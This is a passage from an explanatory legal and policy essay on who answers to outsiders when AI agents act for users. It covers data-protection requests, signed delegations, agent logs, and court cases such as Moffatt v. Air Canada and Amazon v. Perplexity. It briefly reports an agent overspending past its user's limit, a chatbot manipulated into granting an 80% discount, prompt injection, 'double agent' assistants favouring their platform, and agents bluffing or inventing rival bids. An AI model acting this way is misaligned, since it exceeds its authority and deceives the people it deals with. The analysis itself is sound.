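The company that runs Ben's assistant is in a different position because, under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the law still applies to organisations that provide the means for private people to process data. Europrivacy reports that the European Data Protection Board takes a similar view of smart glasses: someone who films friends may be exempt, but the manufacturer and the app provider cannot pass their own duties on to the user.

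How much this helps Ana depends on what the company does with the conversations. If it also uses them for its own purposes, such as improving its models, it is a "controller" of that data and must answer her request. If it only stores and processes them on Ben's behalf, it is a "processor", and the duty to answer would fall on Ben as the controller, but he is exempt. Ana would then have no one to ask under data protection law, and she might need a court to order Ben or the company to produce the record.

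Even a company that has to answer may struggle to find Ana's data, because it stores the conversation under Ben's account. If she knows him only as "pianofan22", she should send the company that name, the date and a few of the messages.

### Identifiers, signed delegations and payment mandates

Several technical proposals would give the people on the other side some evidence at the time of the deal, so they would not have to request it later.

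An agent identifier is a label that the company running an agent assigns to that particular agent. The agent presents the label when it contacts a website or another agent, and the recipient can use it to look up whatever information the company has attached, such as the developer's name or a safety certificate. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that services could refuse agents without suitable identifiers. Identifiers would also help investigators find the right logs and combine them if one agent passed work to another. The recipient sees the label and any public details, but the company keeps the log.

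Authenticated delegation adds proof of who authorised the agent. Shi and DiFranzo cite work by South and colleagues (2025) that treats this authority as limited in scope and something that can be audited and revoked. The design uses three digital documents: one identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, signed by the user, links the two and states what the agent may do and until when. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The agent presents the documents to a service, which checks them and can keep copies. A company's computer can do this automatically, but Ana, who reads messages on her phone, would need the marketplace to do it for her.

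A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent did what its user wanted. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, points out that an agent can carry out dangerous instructions from an authenticated user. Trustworthy tools can also cause harm after a prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads. The delegation would look valid in both cases.

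The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, applies the same idea to purchases. A buyer who is present reviews and signs a cart mandate, which lists the goods and the price and already carries the merchant's signature. A buyer who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as "two tickets, under €200, before Friday", and the agent may buy once it finds a match. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate showing that an agent took part.

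The merchant can use its copies as evidence if the buyer later disputes the charge. Mandates could therefore partly correct chargebacks' bias towards buyers. They don't help bystanders, such as diners who can't get a table, because bystanders are not part of the transaction. They might not have helped Ana either, since her sale never reached a checkout.

Companies already have commercial reasons to keep some records. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned advise developers to log the terms of service that agents accept and show them to users, partly so that platforms will be more willing to let the agents in. A platform can insist on this because it can block an agent, but a person selling one piano has no such leverage.

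### What an investigator needs, and what Ana needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator needs to find out why an agent caused harm. Their list has three parts:

- activity logs, including the prompts, the outside information the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions and the times
- documentation of the system, a history of changes to it and, in serious cases, access to the system itself so that investigators can recreate the incident
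- information about the agent's tools, such as what a shopping cart contained before and after the agent used it

One example is a support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice when the database's request limit blocks the lookup. The customer sees only a wrong answer, but the tool's error log would show the cause.

Ezell and colleagues recommend including redacted logs in the incident report and keeping fuller logs for investigators who ask. They also recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend it if an investigation requires, and set a longer period from the start for agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange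 for the developer to store nothing by default. Someone who spends five weeks arguing with customer service could therefore find that the developer no longer has a copy, although the company that deployed the agent might still have its own.

Ana doesn't need to know why the agent overspent. She needs enough to show that there was a deal and whom to hold to it. Five entries would do:

| Entry | In the piano sale | What it helps Ana to prove |
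|---|---|---|
| The act | Acceptance of the piano at €850 | The price, even if Ben deletes his messages |
| The time | Saturday, 14:32 | That she turned the other buyers away after the acceptance, not before |
| The authority claimed | Acting for Ben, with no mention of a limit or confirmation | That she had no warning that the price was provisional |
| The person responsible | Ben, and the company that provides the assistant | Whom to claim against, especially if the account is "pianofan22" |
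| A contact | An address for disputes | Where she sent her complaint, and when |

The entries also need a reference number that Ana and the company share. Ana should receive her copy at the time, signed by Ben's side. If only Ben or his provider holds the record, she has to trust that nobody changed it after the dispute began.

These entries would give her good evidence for her €150 claim. They would not show whether Ben set a limit of €600, but she doesn't need to know that if the law treats the program as his tool. She would still need a way to get paid, because, as Shi and DiFranzo write, a log can be evidence in a procedure that holds someone to account but is not the procedure itself.

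### Keeping Ben's limit private

Ben has a reasonable objection to fuller records. If sellers can read his agent's instructions before they agree a price, anyone willing to take €500 will ask for €600. The complete log might also contain his emails, his bank balance and the addresses of other sellers. Fuller records could also harm Ana, because a log that proves her sale may show that she was short of money. The AEPD lists excessive retention among the threats agents pose and recommends strict limits on how long organisations keep data.

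Shi and DiFranzo propose keeping one record and giving each reader a different view of it. Ana would see the five entries, an auditor would see the permissions and policies that applied, and the developer would see the technical steps. All the views would carry the same reference number.

This would work well for the piano sale, because Ana can make her case without the confidential parts, but less well when the dispute is about those parts. Suppose Ben argues the price was an obvious mistake and produces an instruction with a €600 limit. If he chooses what Ana sees, she can't rule out that he wrote the instruction after the quarrel. A court could examine the full log, as courts already do with trade secrets, but only if somebody had preserved it, and few people would go to court over €150.

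Cryptography offers an easier check. Before the negotiation starts, Ben's assistant could combine the limit with a long random number, compute a short code from the two, and send Ana only the code. She can't work out the limit from it. If a dispute follows, Ben reveals the limit and the random number, and Ana's software repeats the calculation. A matching code proves that Ben's side had fixed the limit before the bargaining began. Without the random number, Ana could find the limit by computing the code for every price up to €900 and seeing which one matched.

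## Decided cases and liability rules: who has had to pay

Even if Ana can prove what Ben's agent wrote, she gets her €150 only if Ben pays voluntarily or a court orders him to. Few disputes of this kind have reached a ruling. In the best-known case that ended in payment, the customer received about 800 Canadian dollars because a chatbot had misstated an airline's refund policy.

### An airline's chatbot and a bereavement fare

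On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer explained. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

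Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, mostly in writing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but the phrase comes from Rivers, who was summarizing an argument that Air Canada had not explained.

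Rivers held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The link to the correct policy was no defence, because customers do not have to check one part of a website against another.

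He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The decision gives the price of the two tickets as $1,630.36, but the fares it lists add up to $1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have received $10 too little.

Air Canada also lost because it produced little evidence. It relied on contract terms that it didn't submit. It also offered no figure for the bereavement fare, so Rivers accepted the $380 an employee had quoted Moffatt by telephone. Moffatt, by contrast, had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

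The decision carries little weight as precedent. Business Law Today points out that a tribunal made it, not a court, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Its legal basis is also narrow. Negligence requires a lack of reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. That defence would not apply if the customer could show that the chatbot's answer was a term of the contract. Rivers did not consider whether it was, or whether the chatbot had apparent authority.

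### Later disputes about what a machine said

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a dispute from February 2026 that is closer to a promise by an agent. A customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80%, then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The checkout rejected the chatbot's code, so the customer paid a deposit and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The story comes from an anonymous Reddit post, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

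Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should normally bind a business to its chatbot's promises, because the business chooses and monitors the chatbot, while customers can't tell which promises it was allowed to make. This argument suits someone like Moffatt, who asked a simple question and got a plausible answer. The British customer's case is weaker, because the hour of persuasion and the rejected code both gave reason to doubt that the owner had agreed to 80%.

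Hinojosa also doubts that a standard disclaimer should protect a business whose chatbot serves as its official customer service. A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is less useful than a notice that Ben must confirm any price, because the customer can't tell from the general warning which statements to check.

Disclaimers did help the defendant in a 2025 American case. Mark Walters, a radio host who was not a customer of OpenAI, sued the company after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any loss he could recover damages for. An airline customer who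 asks the airline about its own fares has a much better reason to believe the answer than the journalist had.

German courts have been more willing to help people in Walters's position. In September 2025 a Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. Campact received no compensation.

California has since barred by statute the argument that Rivers found remarkable. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that under AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by saying the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove the rest of their case, and defendants can argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame.

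### Trades between programs at 250 times the market price

On 19 April 2017, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, in 13 trades on an exchange run by the Singapore company Quoine. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Programs made all the trades without human involvement.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal traced the disputed trades to a password change. Quoine's own trading program supplied most of the orders on the exchange. After changing some passwords on 13 April, Quoine forgot to make a related change to that program, which then could not read outside prices and stopped placing new orders. As the remaining orders ran out, the exchange flagged two customers trading with borrowed ether as people who might not be able to repay it, and automatically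 bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the firm's program would keep running when it had too few orders to work from.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Under the exchange's terms, filled orders were irreversible. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. Under Singapore law, this defence requires that the other side actually knew of the mistake or, in a more flexible version, that it behaved unconscionably and should have known. B2C2's program could not know anything, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

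The court assessed the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. Quoine wanted it to imagine the traders meeting face to face, arguing that anyone would then have noticed a price 250 times too high. The majority rejected this as artificial because the parties had agreed to let their programs trade. It asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or had reason to know that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. It also considered anything he learned before the trades. Boonen had not seriously expected any trade at that price and had not known of Quoine's fault, so the majority upheld the contracts.

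Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that four judges formed the majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine reverse them. The judgment does not set a sum, because the trial judge had left damages for later. The trial judge had also refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

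The ruling comes from Singapore's highest court, and courts in England and other common-law countries may find it persuasive. But the majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Boonen had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin himself, whereas nobody at the company behind Ben's assistant chose €850 for a piano. Examining a programmer's state of mind would therefore reveal little in Ben's case.

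The majority also considered the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", and this part of its test would work better for AI agents. Suppose Ana also uses an agent, and Ben's agent offers it €8,500. If Ana sees the offer, suspects an error and lets her agent accept, her own knowledge counts against her. If she is asleep, the programmer test might let her keep the bargain, but Mance's approach would not.

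### Can a software vendor be the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday to screen applicants. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

American laws against discrimination in hiring bind employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent. In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his claims of disparate impact proceed, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever the intention. She reasoned that Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. In her view, the employers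 had therefore delegated part of their hiring, and it didn't matter whether they delegated it to software or to people.

Under this theory, the agent is the company Workday, which can pay damages, unlike a program. Applicants also don't have to sue 100 employers separately. The EU's Court of Justice took a comparable step in *SCHUFA* by holding that a credit bureau's score could itself be the decision.

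The main objection is that an agent must act under the principal's control, and employers can't inspect or direct Workday's scoring. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can reconfigure or switch off features, overrule individual results and end the contract. The right to end the contract is weak evidence of control, since any customer can leave a supplier, but the power to overrule a result resembles a manager's power over a recruiter. Chang would not extend the theory to a vendor that supplies a database of applicants without scoring them.

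In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a nationwide collective action, which allows other applicants aged 40 or over to join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. According to HR Dive, Workday argues that the age discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. Lin rejected that argument, and in March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial. If it wins on this point, the collective action fails even if Workday was the employers' agent.

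Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* found that an order of 6 March 2026 changed very little, despite the attention it received. Fellows's *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (2026) reported at the start of July that Judge Lin had largely refused Workday's latest request to dismiss parts of the case. The law firm Duane Morris describes that ruling as mainly procedural. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and Workday has not had to pay any damages.

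### Amazon and shopping agents that don't identify themselves

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon, one of the world's largest companies, is the party dealing with someone else's agent. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and bar them from customers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity declined to add the line of text that would have identified the assistant to Amazon's servers and allowed Amazon to block it.

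Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the trial court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's site while the case continued. The court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court therefore treated the assistant as a tool, which meant that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. A broader reading of the Act could have made ordinary shoppers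 criminals for using such a browser.

The judges limited the ruling to this design, and the outcome might differ for an agent that contacts Amazon directly from its developer's servers. They also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of use as a contract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant.

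Amazon has now turned to contract law. Its amended complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September. Amazon's customers agreed to its terms, but Amazon may have to show that Perplexity accepted them too or wrongly led customers to break them. Contract claims of this kind can succeed. LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the hacking law, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in 2022 with an agreed judgment for $500,000.

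Amazon can block an agent without waiting for a judgment if it can recognise the agent by other means. In September it began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see users' passwords. A private seller who suspects that an agent is writing to her can also stop replying, but she has no technical staff to detect it and may lose an honest buyer.

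No court has finally decided whether a website may insist that shopping agents identify themselves, though contract law probably lets a website set that condition for people who accept its terms. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act would not help a company in Amazon's position, because it requires disclosure to natural persons, not to servers. The Ninth Circuit's view of the assistant as the user's tool is also consistent with holding Ben to his agent's messages. But the court was interpreting a criminal statute, and another court could view the assistant differently in a contract case.

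### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

None of these cases gives an injured stranger a claim against the company that built an agent. In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 creates such a claim for some kinds of harm. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

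The directive lets any natural person harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence or having bought the product, which makes it valuable to bystanders. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account any ability it has to keep learning after release.

Two provisions address the company's control of the evidence. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that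 a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

However, the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for professional purposes, and data that they use even partly for professional purposes. If an agent tidying a family's shared folder permanently deletes a cousin's photographs, the cousin could have a claim. Ana could not recover her €150 under the directive, nor could Moffatt recover his fare, because their losses were purely financial. The directive also wouldn't cover discrimination like that alleged against Workday.

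The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a breach of duty and an AI system's output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It could have helped people claim for financial loss or discrimination where national law allows it. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters more to a rejected job applicant than to Ana, whose contract claim doesn't depend on fault.

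### Chargebacks and card issuers

People who paid by card may be able to recover their money without suing. In a chargeback, the customer's bank reverses a payment under the card network's rules, for instance because the goods never arrived or did not match their description, or because the seller promised a refund and did not give it. Customers often have about 120 days to request a chargeback. The seller can contest it with evidence, and the bank or the card network then decides.

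A customer with a screenshot of a chatbot promising a refund can send it to the bank as evidence, although the business can answer with its published policy. British credit-card holders have a stronger right. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card issuer is jointly liable for a seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A British customer in Moffatt's position who had paid by credit card for a ticket in that price range could have claimed against the issuer, which would have found it hard to ignore the claim as the airline did.

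Chargebacks help only people who have paid, so they are useless to a rejected applicant, a diner who can't get a table, or Ana, who never received any money. Sellers, meanwhile, risk a buyer like Ben having a valid payment reversed. It is difficult to decide whether a payment counts as unauthorised when an agent had permission to use the card but exceeded its limit. Banks' answers will affect sellers long before many of these disputes reach a court.

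### Why there are so few rulings

| Case | The person or company affected by the software | What they have obtained | Weight as precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | An airline customer | $812.02 (Canadian) | A small-claims decision that binds no court |
| *Quoine* | A trading firm whose sales the exchange cancelled | A finding of breach of contract, with damages left for later | Singapore's highest court, on deterministic programs |
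| *Walters* | A radio host | Nothing | A state trial court |
| *Mobley* | Job applicants | No damages so far | Rulings before trial |
| *Amazon* | An online shop | No damages so far, and a temporary ban since lifted | A federal appeals court, on hacking law only |

None of these courts treated the software itself as responsible. They differ on which company or person behind it should be liable, and because each applied a different law, their decisions don't establish a general rule about agents.

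Small claims rarely produce rulings because they take so much effort to pursue. Moffatt spent 15 months on a claim worth about $650, in a tribunal designed to be cheap and usable without a lawyer. Air Canada had offered a $200 coupon, and if Moffatt had accepted it as a settlement, there would probably have been no decision. Companies have good reason to settle the claims they are most likely to lose, and settlements are often confidential. In the United States, many companies' terms also require disputes to go to private arbitration.

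People who sue tend to have proof, as Moffatt and B2C2 did, so these cases can't show what share of the people affected get their money back.

If Ben lives in another EU country, Ana can use the European Small Claims Procedure, which handles claims of up to €5,000 mostly in writing and doesn't require a lawyer. But the claim form must include the defendant's name and address, which she can't give if all she has is "pianofan22".

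## Arguments about how much an agent owes to people it does not represent

An assistant may help Ben by withholding his name, and unlike a human broker, it doesn't risk having to pay Ana itself. So somebody has to decide beforehand how an agent should treat people it doesn't represent. Legislators, developers and scholars disagree about this, partly over what is fair and partly over how agents and people behave.

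### Loyalty to the user

The simplest view is that an agent should serve its principal while general law protects everyone else. A lawyer who tried to get the best price for both the buyer and the seller of a house would be of little use to either, so the buyer's lawyer works for the buyer, and the seller relies on her own lawyer and on the law against fraud.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, based the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on this view. He introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*). Warner's office (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave much like a fiduciary, someone legally obliged to put another person's interests first. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, warns of "double agents", assistants that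 appear to work for a shopper but favour the platform that supplies them.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, would let people appoint an agent to act for them on any platform with more than 50 million American customers. The agent would have a duty not to benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Users could not waive these duties. The agent would also have to keep real-time records, but only for the user, who could tell it to delete them. Ben could therefore erase the record Ana needs, unless another law required someone to keep it.

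The AI AGENT Act would give large platforms more protection from other people's agents than it would give smaller businesses. Large platforms could block agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, fail reasonable security standards, or come from providers not registered with the FTC. They could also charge for heavy traffic. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary by Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Smaller businesses would get only a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse or honest mistakes involving agents.

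Ana is neither a business nor a government. If she used the same marketplace as Ben, she could complain to the FTC about his agent, but the duty it broke by overspending was owed to Ben. The bill wouldn't help her enforce the €850 price either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill as introduced does not address when an agent legally binds its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the losses when an agent exceeds its authority.

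Loyalty is also hard to check. Goodman points out that an agent may misjudge what its user wants, and that an honest mistake can look the same as favouring the platform. If Ben's assistant pays €850, he can't easily tell whether it misread him or its provider earns a commission. That is a reason to keep better records, whatever one thinks agents owe to outsiders.

The weaker premise is that general law will protect everyone else. The law protects Ana reasonably well if she can find Ben but much less if she can't, and it offers little to a diner who never learns that a bot took the table. The comparison with lawyers also assumes that both sides are represented. Ana is typing her own replies on her phone, while Ben's agent can compare her price with hundreds of others before it answers.

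### Agents that obey the law themselves

Human agents owe their principals loyalty, but they have no duty to follow unlawful instructions. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building a similar limit into AI agents. They focus on agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and could therefore commit crimes and other wrongs as well as experts could. They argue that such an agent should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve its principal.

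Their argument, as quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), rests on the point that agency law developed on the assumption that agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law". A principal who wants to defraud a supplier normally has to find an employee willing to risk prison. Software removes that obstacle, so the same rules protect outsiders less than they used to. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, apply the argument to government. An official can refuse an unlawful order to cut off someone's benefits, but software that replaces the official won't refuse unless somebody has designed it to.

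Warner's draft has no express exception for unlawful directions. A court would probably supply one, since nobody can reasonably expect help with a crime, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

Obeying the law is a lower standard than treating people well. Since 2025, New York has prohibited services from selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's agreement, so a law-following agent would have to refuse that work there, but it could still take tables for resale in a place without such a law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when software does them at high speed or large scale. For example, it is ordinary, if slightly rude, for a buyer to ask two sellers to hold a piano over the weekend, but an agent that asks 300 sellers ties up the local market, probably without breaking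 any law.

The law can also be uncertain. When two courts disagreed about Perplexity's access to Amazon, an agent designed to follow the law would have had to guess which was right. An agent should probably refuse clear violations and ask a human about doubtful cases, although asking too often would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

None of this would have prevented Ana's loss. Ben's assistant broke no law by agreeing to €850, and it wasn't trying to deceive her.

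### What developers tell their models about other people

Some developers already ask their agents to do more than obey the law. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes Claude's principals, who can give it instructions, from people whose interests count but who can't instruct it, such as the other speaker when Claude translates for someone. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. Anthropic also wants Claude to practically never lie to anyone it deals with, and to never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

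OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and by default gives no authority to instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. The 2025 versions rule out illegal actions, but their main rule against lying is a default against misleading the user. A seller can therefore be less sure what to expect when the model writes to her on someone else's behalf.

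Anthropic's rule seems the better starting point for an agent, because it covers the people who can't choose the model or change its settings. But both documents are company policies that the companies can rewrite and Ana can't enforce, and a model may not behave as its developer intended. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines how framing, context and social signals affect compliance, and the user controls much of the framing. If honesty towards outsiders is important enough to require, voluntary rules won't be sufficient, because the users most likely to cheat will choose products that don't follow them.

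### Kolt's case for counting everyone affected

Kolt thinks developers have defined the problem too narrowly. They have mostly tried to make one agent pursue one person's goals reliably, which he calls "single-single" alignment. An agent that does this perfectly can still harm others. His example is an agent that runs an online business and discriminates unfairly on price or buys products that do serious environmental damage. He wants agents to promote a wider range of interests. In support, he notes that the law already deals with agents who serve several principals, such as a trustee who must treat several beneficiaries impartially.

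The comparison with a trustee doesn't fit bargaining. A trustee's beneficiaries all have a claim on the same fund, and the trustee must look after all of them. Ben and Ana have opposing interests in the price, so an agent that was impartial between €600 and €900 would no longer be Ben's agent. Kolt himself cites Khan and Pozen's warning that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties is close to a contradiction, and he leaves open whose interests agents should serve and how to weigh them.

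His argument works better for the general rules that govern agents. People who sell, apply for jobs or run restaurants could help decide what agents must disclose and how often they may contact strangers, without Ben's agent having to pursue Ana's interests in any particular sale. Developers could also test how their agents affect people on the other side, because a company that measures only whether its users get good prices will not notice that its agent gets those prices by making bookings and abandoning them.

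Kolt also asks what should happen when two agents from the same company bargain with each other. If Ana had used an agent from the same company as Ben's, that company would have both his maximum and her minimum. A law firm generally can't represent both sides of a negotiation unless both give informed consent. Two customers who each believe their assistant is loyal have a similar reason to want the agents kept separate, or at least to know that one company runs both.

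Kolt suggests basing liability on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Both criteria often point to the developer or the company running the agent, which can change its design and see its safety tests. This would help Ana a lot, because she could probably find the company even if she never found Ben. It would also make the company pay for some of Ben's carelessness, and the company would pass that cost on to users who set their limits carefully.

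### Contestation as due process

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue that people need protection when companies use AI to make important decisions about them. They want it to be comparable to American constitutional law, which gives people notice and a hearing before the state takes away certain benefits or property. They also draw lessons from existing private procedures, including those for disputing card charges and copyright takedowns. Contesting a decision after it is made can correct errors, and it also treats the affected person as someone whose account of events matters.

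Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the amount of process due depends on what the person stands to lose, how far more procedure would reduce errors, and what that procedure would cost. The same test might be applied to refunds. Suppose a shop's agent refuses 10,000 refunds of €30 each and gets 5% wrong, so that 500 customers lose a total of €15,000. Having an employee review every refusal at €3 each would cost €30,000. If 800 customers object, reviewing only their cases would cost €2,400. If 250 of the 500 wrongly refused customers are among them and the employee spots every error, those 250 recover €7,500.

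This makes a good case for review on request, even where the sums are small. But 250 customers in the example never object and get nothing. So the shop should also check uncontested refusals for similar errors, particularly if the people who stay silent are older, poorer or less fluent in the language.

A right to contest decisions does little to help someone who is bargaining with an agent. If Ben's agent offers Ana €500 for a piano she thinks is worth €900, a reviewer has no error to correct. Ana needs honest information before she agrees.

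### What may an agent conceal while bargaining?

The American Bar Association's model rules prohibit lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to third parties. But lawyers generally don't have to volunteer facts, and the official comments say that estimates of value and a client's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact. A lawyer can therefore keep a client's limit secret and can usually bluff about it. Inventing a rival bid, however, can be grounds for a lawsuit. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had falsely claimed that someone else had offered $10,000 a year for the premises.

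Suppose Ben's limit really is €600 and his agent thinks the piano is worth €800.

| What the agent writes to Ana | A lawyer under the American model rules | An agent that must not lie |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the limit | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Ben won't go above €500" | Usually allowed | Not allowed |
| "This piano is worth €500 at most" | Usually allowed | Not allowed |
| "Another seller wants €450 for the same model" (invented) | Not allowed | Not allowed |
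| "Ben has confirmed the price" (he hasn't) | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Lawyers are allowed to bluff because everyone in a negotiation is supposed to know that they do. Ana probably doesn't know that software might bluff too. "Ben won't go above €500" sounds like a negotiating position when a person says it, but from a program it may sound like a report of the limit Ben entered. If people take such statements literally, the excuse for bluffing doesn't apply to agents, and they should follow the stricter rule.

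The stricter rule needn't disadvantage Ben much, but his agent has to apply it carefully. If it states his limit whenever the truth helps him and declines to answer whenever the truth would hurt, Ana can learn something from each refusal, so it should decline every time. Or Ben could let it state the real limit from the start. A seller who knows that the agent can't lie would believe the €600 and stop wasting time, though she would also have no reason to accept less.

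The comments to the model rules for lawyers treat hiding the existence of a principal like bluffing about price, unless hiding it is fraud. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, an AI agent should name the person it acts for. Holding software to a higher standard than lawyers is reasonable here, because if the principal is hidden, nobody can sue the software instead.

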